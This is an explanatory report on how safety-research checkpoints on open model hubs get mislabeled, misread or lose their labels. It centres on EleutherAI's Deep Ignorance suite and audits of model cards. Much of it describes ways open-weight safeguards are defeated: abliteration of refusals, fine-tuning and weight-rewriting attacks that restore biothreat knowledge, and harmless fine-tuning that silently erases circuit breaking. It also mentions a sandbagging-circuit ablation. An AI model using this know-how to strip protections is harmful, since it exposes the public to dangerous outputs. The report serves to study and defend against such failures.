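# Mislabeled and Misread Safety Research Models on Open Model Hubs

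## How open models are published, copied and reused

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, study it, alter it and publish the altered version. Most downloading and republishing happens on hubs, public sites that host model weights. The company Hugging Face runs the largest hub, whose catalogue page, *Models*, lists 3,192,960 models. Smaller hubs include the library of Ollama, a program for running models at home.

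Some models on open hubs come from safety researchers, who study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. They publish models with protections, but also models their experiments needed that lack some or all of these protections, such as an untreated baseline, a version without one of the safeguards, or a model deliberately trained to misbehave. All of these are on the same hub, often in the same account, and their names may differ by only one word. Someone who picks the wrong one gets no error message, because the model works, but it may answer requests that the protected version would refuse.

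### Base models, instruct models and derivatives

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, because documents such as exam papers list one question after another. Further training on instructions and good responses turns the base model into an instruct model, which developers often label with "Instruct", "chat" or "it" (for "instruction-tuned") in the name.

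Refusal training usually happens at this later stage. Developers gather requests the model should decline, show it refusals or reward it for refusing, and adjust the weights until it is likely to refuse such requests. They also include harmless requests that sound alarming, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. A base model has usually had no refusal training, so it can lack safeguards even though nobody removed them. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can weaken it, on purpose or by accident.

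People often modify a published model's weights to make a new model, called a derivative. *Model Cards*, Hugging Face's documentation guide, distinguishes four relations between a derivative and its parent, including fine-tuning, adapters and merging. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and produces a full new set of weights. An adapter is a small add-on file that works only with its parent. The common type, LoRA, keeps the parent's weights fixed and trains small tables whose product is added to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights, for example, it can train two tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, with no further training. If one parent refuses harmful requests and the other doesn't, readers can't tell from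 either parent's documentation whether the merged model will refuse them.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

### From upload to use

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found 146 recorded derivatives of one upload, IBM's Granite 3.1. The model had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, yet the tree reached five generations. The mapping depends on parent links in the models' metadata, so the tree leaves out any copy whose uploader named no parent.

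Publishing a model starts with creating a repository, which is a folder with a version history. The uploader adds the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, and a README file. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a separate repository for each variant, so that each has its own address and download count and is easier to find by search. Uploaders can group the variants in a collection. This advice is sensible for an ordinary release, but it puts a safety study's baseline and protected model on separate pages, and a visitor to one may never see the other.

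The hub displays the README as the model card, the model's documentation page. Hugging Face asks uploaders to describe the intended uses, limitations, training, data and test results there, but its course *Building a model card* says that cards are not required for publishing. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues counted had none.

At the top of the README sits a block of metadata, structured fields that software can read. For a compressed copy of an invented model it might look like this:

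```
license: apache-2.0
language: en
base_model: example-lab/harbor-8b
base_model_relation: quantized
tags:
- chemistry
```

Hugging Face describes fields for license, language, task, training data, parent model and test scores, among other things. The hub uses these fields to filter searches, show the license and link a model to its parent. If the uploader names a parent but not the relation, the hub infers the relation. None of the fields is for recording whether a model has had refusal training or was the control condition in an experiment. An uploader can write that in the card or invent a tag for it.

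According to Hugging Face, most users discover models through social media, chat channels or newsletters, so they arrive through a link and a few words from someone else. Those who browse the catalogue see one line per model, with its name, task, size, last update, downloads and likes. On the trending list, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B appears directly above a community build called Qwen-Image-2.1-Uncensored-Quantized, which has 2.18 million downloads. A DeepSeek model a little further down has "abliterated" in its name, which means that someone has edited the model to remove its tendency to refuse. Visitors who don't know the word can't learn about the edit from anything else on that line.

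Loading the model takes one line of Python, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains:

```
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("google/gemma-7b")
```

The software looks up the name in quotation marks, downloads the configuration and weights, builds a network to match the configuration and loads the weights into it. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. A repository may hold many checkpoints, for instance from different stages of training, and the software loads the default unless the programmer specifies another. The programmer can switch from Google's model to one from Meta or Mistral by changing only the text between the quotation marks.

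This step doesn't involve the model card. A programmer who copies the line from a tutorial, or a script that works through a list of names, can load the model without opening its page. *I see models being a whole other thing* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of naming on Hugging Face, describes people who reuse models as relying heavily on names to search, compare and select. The name is therefore the model's address and, for many users, most of its description.

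Home users tend to run a model in compressed form. Ollama can run a quantized file directly from the hub with one command that includes the account and repository names. According to Hugging Face's guide to this feature, Ollama uses a common 4-bit format by default if the repository has one. Whoever packages the copy can also add a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) and change the sampling settings, so a copy may behave differently from the original for reasons unrelated to compression. The guide lists four models to try, including, without comment, an "abliterated" version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

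Someone other than the developer often packages a model for download. Google's documentation for its Gemma models, for example, gives a command that fetches a compressed Gemma from an account called ggml-org. People also build new models from these copies. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's 2026 report on open models, gives 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 for Google's. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds. Many people therefore start from a repackaged copy and may never visit the original model's page.

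In the last stage, inference services resell open models by running them on their own machines and charging for access. The customer sends and receives text but never handles the weights. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* describes a system that connects customers to eighteen such services. The customer names a model, and by default the system picks the fastest available service that runs it. One of the eighteen, Featherless, offers tens of thousands of models, with plans from $25 a month. It automatically adds any public Hugging Face model with at least 100 downloads.

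As stated, that rule depends only on a download count. A hundred downloads is a low threshold, though many models may never reach it. A Chinese-language article, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), reports Hugging Face figures from summer 2026 showing that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Most safety artifacts, meaning the checkpoints and datasets that safety researchers publish, probably have fewer than 200 downloads too. But a few research groups rerunning a paper's experiments could together produce a hundred downloads, which would make a deliberately unprotected model eligible for sale beside ordinary ones.

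### Why researchers publish unprotected models

Safety researchers upload unprotected models mainly so that others can compare them with treated ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a treated model complies with 4% of harmful requests. The treatment had a large effect if the untreated model complied with 70%, but almost none if it complied with 5%. Outsiders who have both models can also run tests that the original researchers didn't think of.

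Publishing a model also helps replication. Another group could retrain the baseline from the description in the paper, but training costs money, and small differences in data or settings produce a somewhat different model. If the two groups then get different results, they can't easily tell whether the models or the tests caused the difference. Sharing the checkpoint lets both groups test the same model, which rules out the model as the cause.

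Researchers also use intentionally unsafe checkpoints for stress tests. For example, a researcher who has built a detector for deceptive models needs to test it on a model that is known to deceive. An intentionally unsafe checkpoint is suitable because its makers know what they trained it to do.

Withholding these models therefore makes readers take the comparison on trust unless they can afford to rebuild the baseline. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* makes the related argument that users who lack the training data and code needed for meaningful modification may be unable to fully audit or secure a system. This applies only partly to checkpoints, because an outsider without the baseline can still attack the protected model and report what breaks, but cannot measure how much the protection added. The benefit of withholding also varies. Some baselines are just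 public base models under new names, so hiding them protects nobody.

### Mislabeled, misread, and label loss

Confusion between protected and unprotected models can arise in three ways, and they call for different remedies. The examples below are all invented.

A model is mislabeled when its name, card or metadata is false, or omits a fact needed to judge safety. Suppose a university group trains a protected model and a baseline, swaps the two folders during the upload, and publishes the baseline weights as "harbor-8b-protected". That model is mislabeled whether the false name was a mistake or a deliberate lie. A model that the group trained to give dangerous medical advice would also be mislabeled if the group left its card blank.

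A model is misread when its label is accurate but a person or program takes it to mean something else. In an invented example, a group removes documents about pathogens from its training data, names the resulting model "harbor-8b-filtered", and explains the removal in the model card. A developer building a homework helper sees "filtered", assumes the model screens its answers for children, and installs it.

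Label loss occurs when someone copies or modifies a model and its accurate original label goes missing or changes. In a hypothetical case, a group publishes "harbor-8b-trained-to-lie" with a warning in the first line of the card. A hobbyist compresses it for home use and uploads the copy as "harbor-8b-GGUF" (GGUF is a file format for compressed models). The copy's card, filled in by a script, lacks the warning.

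Taken on its own, the hobbyist's copy is mislabeled too. Label loss is a separate category because the original researchers did nothing wrong, and better documentation on their page would not have helped unless it was copied along with the weights. The boundary between a mislabeled and a misread model is less clear because it depends on which facts a reader needs. The word "filtered" was accurate, but some would say that a name so easy to misunderstand is already a bad label. Here a case counts as misreading if the card or metadata would have corrected the mistake for someone who read it.

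### Three grades of evidence

The invented examples show that a plausible story about any of these failures is easy to tell, so the kind of evidence for a real case matters.

The strongest grade of evidence is a recorded mistaken use, where someone documented that a person, team or program mistook a safety artifact for something else and used it. The middle grade is a recorded label fault, where anyone can confirm from the repository or a saved copy that the label is false or missing, but no mistaken use is known. The weakest grade is a plausible risk, where each step could happen but nobody has shown that the whole sequence did. On the evidence above, the resale of an unprotected research model through an automatic catalogue belongs in this grade. Misreading rarely fits the middle grade because the label is accurate, so the evidence is either an actual misreading or an argument that one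 might happen.

Mistaken uses are hard to observe. Hubs count downloads but do not record what the models are used for. A model running on a home computer sends no usage data to anyone, and Featherless advertises that it never logs its customers' prompts. A short list of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that mistakes are rare, but it does not show that they are common either.

Large download counts for models with refusals removed don't show that people misunderstand what they are downloading. Someone who downloads an "uncensored" model because they want one that doesn't refuse has read the label correctly, so any harm that follows doesn't come from mistaking the model for something else.

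## What a safety study publishes, and what "hardened" means

A single safety study may publish a dozen or more checkpoints, but only some have the protection being studied. Researchers use the others to measure the protection's effect. They use some of the names for these different kinds of checkpoints loosely, and "ablation" sounds almost exactly like "abliteration", which means removing a model's refusals.

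### Kinds of research checkpoint

Suppose a study tests a protection that combines a filter on the training data with a round of extra training at the end. The treated model has both ingredients and the baseline has neither. The developers trained the baseline on the same amount of text with the same settings, so any difference between the two models should come from the treatment. An ablation is a version of the treated model with one ingredient left out. If the ablation without the filter does as well as the full treatment, the filter was probably contributing little. An ablation is therefore a partly protected model, and researchers usually build it because they don't yet know how much protection is left.

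The similar word "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliterate", describes a model whose refusals somebody has removed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well open models withstand modification, lists abliteration among the ways to remove a model's guardrails with few resources. But an ablation from the invented study might refuse just as often as the fully treated model.

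Researchers who study the inner workings of networks also use "ablated" to mean that a component has been switched off to see what changes. Caleb DeLeeuw made *Llama-3.2-1B-sandbag-circuit-ablated* (2026) from a small Meta model by switching off a few components that suppressed correct answers when the prompt asked for wrong ones. The edited model is more likely to answer such prompts correctly, so it is, if anything, more honest than its parent. Featherless lists it in its catalogue, where it is described as a research tool.

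An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Researchers use a series of them to see when an ability appears. If researchers add a protection late in training, the model's earlier checkpoints don't have it, even though they are in the same repository under the same name.

Intentionally unsafe checkpoints and refusal-removed models overlap, since a laboratory may remove a model's refusals for an experiment. But they tend to endanger different people. A refusal-removed model usually gives ordinary users the same help as its parent, but it also helps someone who makes a harmful request. An intentionally unsafe checkpoint may lie or give bad medical advice to someone who asked an innocent question.

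A guard model is a classifier that reads a piece of text, such as a user's request or an assistant's reply, and outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". It protects people only when a developer connects it to an assistant and blocks whatever it flags. Someone who downloads a guard model expecting a safe chatbot will get a program that outputs labels. The guard doesn't change the assistant itself, so the assistant is no safer when someone runs it without the guard.

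### Eighteen models from one study

The Deep Ignorance suite, which the research group EleutherAI published on Hugging Face, includes most of these kinds. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the models for *Deep Ignorance*, which tests whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects an open model better than adding a safeguard afterwards. A safeguard added afterwards mostly suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a model that never learned the material would have to learn it from scratch.

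The hazard in the study was biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover related topics that biologists consider harmless in themselves, so a high score is a proxy for dangerous knowledge and doesn't show that a model could help anyone build a weapon.

Both filters flag every document that contains two or more terms from a list of 6,178 specialist terms. The strong filter discards all flagged documents. The weak filter sends them to a classifier and keeps those it classifies as harmless. For example, the word list might flag a hygiene leaflet that mentions pathogens, but the classifier might clear it. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training, called pretraining, and 9.36% in the second, called annealing. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens (words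 or parts of words) of web text. Annealing used another 50 billion, with more science and more worked instructions.

All eighteen models have 6.9 billion weights and the same architecture. The names record what differs between them. After the prefix "deep-ignorance", they are built from these parts:

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| unfiltered | Full training data, with nothing removed |
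| pretraining-stage | Training stopped before annealing |
| e2e | "End to end": the same filter in both stages |
| strong-filter | Word list only |
| weak-filter | Word list, then classifier |
| extra-weak-filter | As above, with a classifier setting that removes far less |
| pt, anneal | The filter just named applies to pretraining, or to annealing |
| cb | Circuit breaking |
| lat | Latent adversarial training |
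| knowledge-corrupted | Trained on deliberately false biology |

Circuit breaking is a safeguard that developers add after training. It trains small adapters at several layers to keep the network's internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to move it in a direction unrelated to the original on harmful text, so that later layers receive nothing they can use. Latent adversarial training makes the safeguard harder to undo. While training the safeguard, developers disturb the internal activity in ways chosen to bring the unwanted answers back, and train the model to withhold them anyway.

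The two knowledge-corrupted models were a failed attempt at protection. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite biology papers with false facts and mixed the results into the training data, hoping that a model trained on false facts would be harder to teach the correct ones than a model that had learned neither. In one sample rewrite, the anthrax bacterium is cone-shaped and reproduces by budding. They found no compelling evidence that this worked better than filtering alone. The "weak" version has errors meant to seem plausible to a layperson, while the "strong" version is close to nonsense, so the "weak" model is probably more dangerous for a student with a biology question.

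The names can mislead in other ways. In their main results, O'Brien and colleagues use "Weak Filter" to refer to the model named "strong-filter-pt-weak-filter-anneal". The model named "e2e-weak-filter" is a different one, and the paper reports on it only in an appendix. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection page clears this up with one-line notes on most models, but a visitor who follows a direct link to a model will not see them.

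The number of baselines is unclear. EleutherAI describes the suite as one baseline and 17 models with filtering or some other safety intervention, but one of the 17, "pretraining-stage-unfiltered", has had neither. It is the untreated model without the annealing stage. The full model list also has a group headed "Unfiltered Baseline Models", and two of its three models have had circuit breaking. "Baseline" here means that the data was unfiltered, so a reader who takes it to mean "unprotected" will be wrong about those two.

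Besides the eighteen models, the collection includes one whose name, "random-init", indicates a network with random starting weights, and ten repositories for raw training files. Most of the eighteen also have intermediate checkpoints. The four pretraining-stage models have 101 each, so their repositories hold about 400 versions of the weights.

This release is generous, since few outsiders could afford to rebuild a baseline. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the computing contract for all its pretraining runs at $476,000. The two models without any intervention have the most downloads on the collection page, 407 and 384, compared with 161 for the end-to-end strong filter. People seem to want the untreated models, though perhaps only because researchers need them for comparisons. Both are above the hundred downloads at which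 Featherless says it adds public models automatically.

### The best score under an "unfiltered" name

The model card gives test results for fifteen of the eighteen models. The biothreat figure is the average score on two versions of WMDP-Bio, and lower is better. The general figure is the average score on four ordinary tests of knowledge, language and common sense, and higher is better.

| Model | Filter | Added safeguard | Biothreat knowledge | General ability |
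|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | None | None | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| e2e-strong-filter | Strong | None | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| unfiltered-cb | None | Circuit breaking | 29.29% | 54.11% |
| pretraining-stage-weak-filter | Weak, no annealing | None | 29.12% | 58.98% |
| unfiltered-cb-lat | None | Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 25.93% | 56.43% |
| e2e-strong-filter-cb-lat | Strong | Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 25.87% | 56.60% |
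| e2e-strong-filter-cb | Strong | Circuit breaking | 25.56% | 52.60% |

Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. The untreated model scores 14.66 points above that, the end-to-end strong filter 4.90, and "unfiltered-cb-lat" only 0.93. A model with "unfiltered" in its name therefore has almost no measurable biothreat knowledge on this test, and it scores lower than every model that has only a filter. Two models score lower than it does, by at most 0.37 points, and both combine the strong filter with circuit breaking.

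The test is reasonably careful. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. The second version of the test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever showing the options together, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

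So the score of "unfiltered-cb-lat" isn't an artifact of a sloppy test, and the name is accurate. "Unfiltered" describes the training data, and "cb-lat" refers to two safeguards that a newcomer is unlikely to recognize. Someone who avoids the model because of the word "unfiltered" would miss one of the best performers in the suite, but choosing it for its score would be a worse mistake for anyone who intends to fine-tune it or passes it to someone who does.

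### How the ranking changes under tampering

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the papers that the test's questions were drawn from. They ran this attack four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA adapters. Each run covered about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which a small company or a determined individual could easily afford.

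According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the circuit-broken model returned to the untreated model's level after only a minor amount of tampering. The filtered models also improved but stayed noticeably below the untreated one, so they now looked safer than the circuit-broken model, which had looked safer before the tampering.

The results for harmless fine-tuning matter more to ordinary users. The researchers repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles selected without regard to biological weapons. The filtered models' biothreat scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training. A hobbyist who fine-tunes "unfiltered-cb-lat" on recipes or company manuals could therefore remove its protection without knowing it was there, and would see no sign of the loss in the new model's general abilities.

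Filtering was not the stronger defense against every attack. When the attackers disturbed the model's internal activity directly instead of changing its weights, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training held up better than filtering on the multiple-choice version of the test but worse on the other version. Circuit breaking also did better when the prompt included sixteen solved examples.

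Adding circuit breaking helped most in an open-book test. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered almost as well as the untreated one because the abstract contained the answer. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly could not answer from the abstract. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book prompts, every defense failed.

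*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the central result, using the same strong-filter and unfiltered checkpoints. Many different sets of weights can give a network exactly the same outputs, much as 3 × 8 and 6 × 4 both make 24. Fine-tuning moves in small steps from the starting weights, so it can go faster from one of these equivalent sets than from another. After fine-tuning, the filtered model reached 58.5% on the attack's training questions. When the researchers first rewrote it in an equivalent form, it reached 69.3%, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any data.

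Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original tamper resistance is simply an artifact of how the weights were written. That seems too strong given their own results. On questions kept out of the attack, the rewritten filtered model got 54.0% and the ordinary unfiltered one got 60.0%. The gap may be noise, since each model had three runs and the spreads overlap, but it isn't evidence that filtering did nothing. Their attacks were also short, at 293 updates. They do show that two files can perform identically on every behavioral test and still differ in how quickly an attacker can retrain them.

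### One model card for the whole suite

The first paragraph of the untreated baseline's model card includes the claim that filtering "results in models that are resistant to tampering". EleutherAI wrote the card for the whole suite, and the claim is a fair summary of the study. But the baseline is the one model the study used to show a lack of resistance. The card's next sentence begins with "This model", so a reader could take the claim to be about the baseline.

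The same text appears elsewhere in the suite. EleutherAI's card for the end-to-end strong filter has the same sentence and table of recommended models. The edit history of another model's card, which nielsr of Hugging Face's staff changed, contains the same table of scores. On the page of the model with strongly corrupted knowledge, nielsr proposed changes under the title *Improve model card* and described them as changes to the card for the Deep Ignorance suite.

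The tags are shared as well. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-strong-knowledge-corrupted* has the tags "safety", "tamper-resistance" and "circuit-breaking", although it has had no circuit breaking and its biology is deliberately wrong. So does EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-e2e-weak-filter*, which has had no circuit breaking either. As a list of the study's topics, the tags are accurate. As a description of the model on the page, two of them are doubtful or false. (The baseline's record of its parent model is also broken, because it points to itself.)

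A shared card lets visitors to any one model see that the others exist, which separate repositories tend to hide, and developers have only one text to keep up to date. The baseline's card also contains the facts needed to correct a wrong impression. Its table has a dash under each kind of treatment for "deep-ignorance-unfiltered", and further down EleutherAI states that the suite is not intended for deployment. By the definitions used here, the baseline is correctly labeled but easy to misread. No one has recorded such a misreading, so the case is graded as plausible risk, the weakest grade of evidence.

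EleutherAI writes in the card that the models "have not undergone any post-training", meaning training after the main run. This is true of the baseline, but the card's own table lists post-training for eight of the eighteen models, six with circuit breaking and two with corrupted knowledge. The statement would be false if copied to any of those eight models' pages. A sentence at the top of each card, such as the "Unfiltered Baseline Model" note already on the collection page, would fix most of this.

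### What "hardened" has to specify

A model is hardened if tests show that it resists a named hazard, under a named kind of misuse or tampering, better than a named comparison model does. The claim covers only the exact checkpoint tested, which also has to be named. The label "resistant to tampering" is too vague because it specifies none of these four things.

A model described as "hardened" needs the hazard named, because protection against one hazard doesn't carry over to another. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two small chat models from another group, one of which had been trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. With plain requests, the filtered model scored 0.00 for harmful compliance and the unfiltered one scored 0.16. After a prompt full of examples of compliance, the filtered model scored higher, at 0.85 against 0.67. The researchers suspect that filtering works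 for precise knowledge that a model can only get from a small set of documents, but not for a general willingness to comply with harmful requests.

The kind of misuse or tampering matters because almost every defense fails against some kind. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, including five that other researchers had defended and released, one of them with circuit breaking. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched through 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost its abilities is not very useful to an attacker. Under its worst qualifying attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from zero to one.

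Reported resistance also varies with who ran the test. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. The second item in the definition should therefore include the size of the attack and, ideally, who carried it out.

A claim that a model resists tampering only has meaning relative to a comparison model. EleutherAI calls filtering tamper-resistant if the filtered model still scores below the untreated model after both have gone through the same attack, and explicitly does not claim that filtering would survive unlimited fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests a method that actively suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. It reports that an attacker needs over 20 times as much medical text to bring this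 model to the level of an unfiltered one as they would need for a model that was only filtered. This sounds like a much bigger result than EleutherAI's, but the baselines differ, and a reader who compared the two without noticing that would misjudge both.

People are most likely to leave out the exact checkpoint. A repository may hold a hundred versions of a model, and testing a protection on the last one gives little evidence about the fiftieth. Even the two versions in Rosati and colleagues' results, which gave identical answers, differed in how fast they could learn. A compressed or fine-tuned copy is also a different checkpoint, and someone would have to test it to know whether it kept the protection.

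"Deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter" meets this definition. The hazard is biothreat knowledge, measured by WMDP-Bio. The tampering is up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant papers, applied to the weights as published. The comparison is "deep-ignorance-unfiltered" after the same fine-tuning. The checkpoint is the final one in EleutherAI's repository. The words "as published" are necessary because of the rewriting attack.

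Yet almost nobody should offer this hardened model to the public. It has had no refusal training, so it will not decline a request for help with fraud or a cyberattack. It doesn't follow instructions and often repeats itself. EleutherAI warns that models in the suite may produce harmful or offensive text and does not intend them for deployment. The model can also answer questions about a paper on a dangerous pathogen if it is given the paper. Even when fully specified, "hardened" covers only one hazard and one kind of attack, so a developer choosing a model for a product needs to know much more.

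## Labels that are false or missing

Anyone can count missing safety information by reading model cards, but showing that a card is wrong usually requires testing the model. Counts of missing information therefore cover far more models than tests for false information do.

### How often cards leave out safety

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) chose four small models with many derivatives on Hugging Face, one each from Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and found 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of them in January 2026. They used a keyword filter to select the 1,298 whose cards used terms related to fine-tuning or safety, such as "lora" or "refusal", then had an AI model answer four yes-or-no questions about each card. By the AI model's count, 1,067 cards documented the purpose of the fine-tuning and 1,060 the method, but only 362 documented the training data and 147 any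 safety-related intent or measures.

Those 147 are 11% of the cards that passed the filter and 5% of all the derivatives. Both percentages are rough. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a fairly small model and probably misclassified some cards. It was only run on cards that passed the filter, and a few of the others may discuss safety in words the filter didn't include. The search also relied on parent tags, so it missed derivatives whose uploaders named no parent. Derivatives of larger models don't seem to be much better documented. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the same procedure found safety documentation in 324 of the 2,322 derivative cards that passed the filter, or 14%.

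A model marked "Yes" for safety notes may still lack safeguards. In their list of tested models, Han and Takahashi record "Yes" for a model whose safety note is a warning that someone removed its refusals. The warning is useful to readers, but if the AI judge also counted such warnings as "Yes", fewer than 147 cards describe a safeguard.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported a much higher figure at almost the same time. It covered the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had safety-related content.

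Much of the gap arises because Chae and colleagues counted any card containing a word from a list based on a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency. The list includes "malware" and "weapon", but also "capabilities", "availability", "synthetic" and "ecosystem". A card that praises a model's coding capabilities would therefore count as safety-related under two headings, information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Those were the two most common headings, with 288 and 256 models. The 75.2% is best read as an upper limit. About a quarter of the most popular open models had no card or a card with none of these words.

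The two groups of models also differ because large companies made many of the 500, while most of the derivatives in the census probably came from individuals and small teams. Chae and colleagues found that a model's developer predicted its safety wording better than its popularity did. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the listed words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in safety wording, but popularity could still matter across the whole hub because all 500 models were very popular.

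Even a card that discusses safety may not help much. Chae and colleagues criticize general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, that omit what the developers tested and when the safeguards fail. They propose a separate safety card for these details. A general warning applies equally to a protected model and its untreated baseline, so readers can't use it to tell the two apart.

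In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined what 100 Hugging Face model cards covered and how thoroughly. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Across these cards and the documentation of five leading commercial models, they found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so readers may not know where to find the information they need.

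Software has less information to use. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an open-source tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool turns each repository into a bill of materials, a structured list of what went into a model and what its makers disclosed. It found a safety-risk assessment for 9.76% of the models, limitations for 16.74%, and a meaningful description for only 0.22%. The last figure is implausibly low as a count of cards with a useful description, so the results depend on the tool as well as the cards. A program that screened models with such a tool would still have only this output to use.

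### Comparing the cards with test results

Han and Takahashi then tested 24 models. They picked them by hand, mostly from those with well-documented cards, and deliberately mixed official releases, coding models, models with refusals removed and two with "hh_harmful" in their names. The averages therefore can't be extended to the whole hub, but each model's results can be compared with its card.

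The audit used 15 public test sets with 12,538 prompts. Five sets test whether a model complies with harmful requests, five cover cyberattacks, three contain harmless requests that sound alarming, and two test general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers set aside about 60% of the prompts for building their safety patch and scored the models on the rest, roughly 5,000. Every model received the same system prompt instructing it to refuse unsafe requests. Three AI models judged each answer by majority vote. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the five harmful-request sets.

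Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 55.8, so even the official model complied with about 44% of the harmful requests. The table compares it with its base model and seven fine-tuned models from the same family. Differences are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model was less safe than Meta's instruct model.

| Model | Safety note in its card | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
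| Vikhr-Instruct | None | +6.19 | +11.57 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Documented safety | −1.09 | −4.89 |
| Abliterated | Refusals removed | −1.92 | +0.73 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Human oversight | −1.98 | +16.21 |
| code-instruct | None | −3.05 | −2.13 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | None | −5.65 | +4.31 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Content safety | −14.16 | −29.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (base model) | Meta's default safety | −17.47 | −34.54 |

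On harmful requests, the five models with a safety note average 7.3 points below Meta's instruct model, and the three without one average 0.8 points below. Eight hand-picked models are too few to show that a note is a bad sign, and one of the five notes is about removing refusals. Still, nothing here suggests that a note makes a model more likely to be safe. Han and Takahashi call such notes "a poor prior", or starting guess, about how a model will behave.

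None of the four coding models in the audit has a safety note in its card, yet all four did worse on harmful requests than the official instruct model they were compared with, by 3.05, 4.12, 13.27 and 13.45 points. The four models span two families and four sizes. Their makers may not have known this, since someone who trains a model to write Python has little reason to test whether it still refuses requests about weapons. But a developer who installs one in a product needs to know that nobody has checked, and a one-line note in the card would be enough.

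### Safer than what?

The model *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, by ahczhg, is the clearest case of a safety label that is hard to interpret. Its card presents it as a model for "Content-Safe Instruction Following" and recommends it for uses including educational tools. "Aegis" refers to the training data, a content safety dataset from Nvidia. In *Llama 3.2 1B Aegis SFT DPO* (2025), the reseller Featherless AI describes the model as "optimized to generate responsible and aligned responses".

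Whether ahczhg's Aegis model is "safer" depends on the comparison. In the audit it scored about 41.6 on harmful requests, which makes it slightly safer than the Meta base model it was built from, which scored about 38.3. It is much less safe than Meta's instruct model, which scored 55.8. The instruct model is the same size, is available from the same hub, and is what most people would otherwise use. The Aegis model even scored 12 points below the model labeled as having its refusals removed.

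ahczhg's card does name a comparison model, base Llama 3.2. A short table lists "Safety Awareness" as "Baseline" for the parent and "Enhanced" for the new model, and the audit is consistent with that. But the table has no scores and no column for the instruct model, and the sample outputs section reads "Coming soon". Of the items that the previous section requires for "hardened", the card gives the comparison model and the checkpoint but not a test or a measured result.

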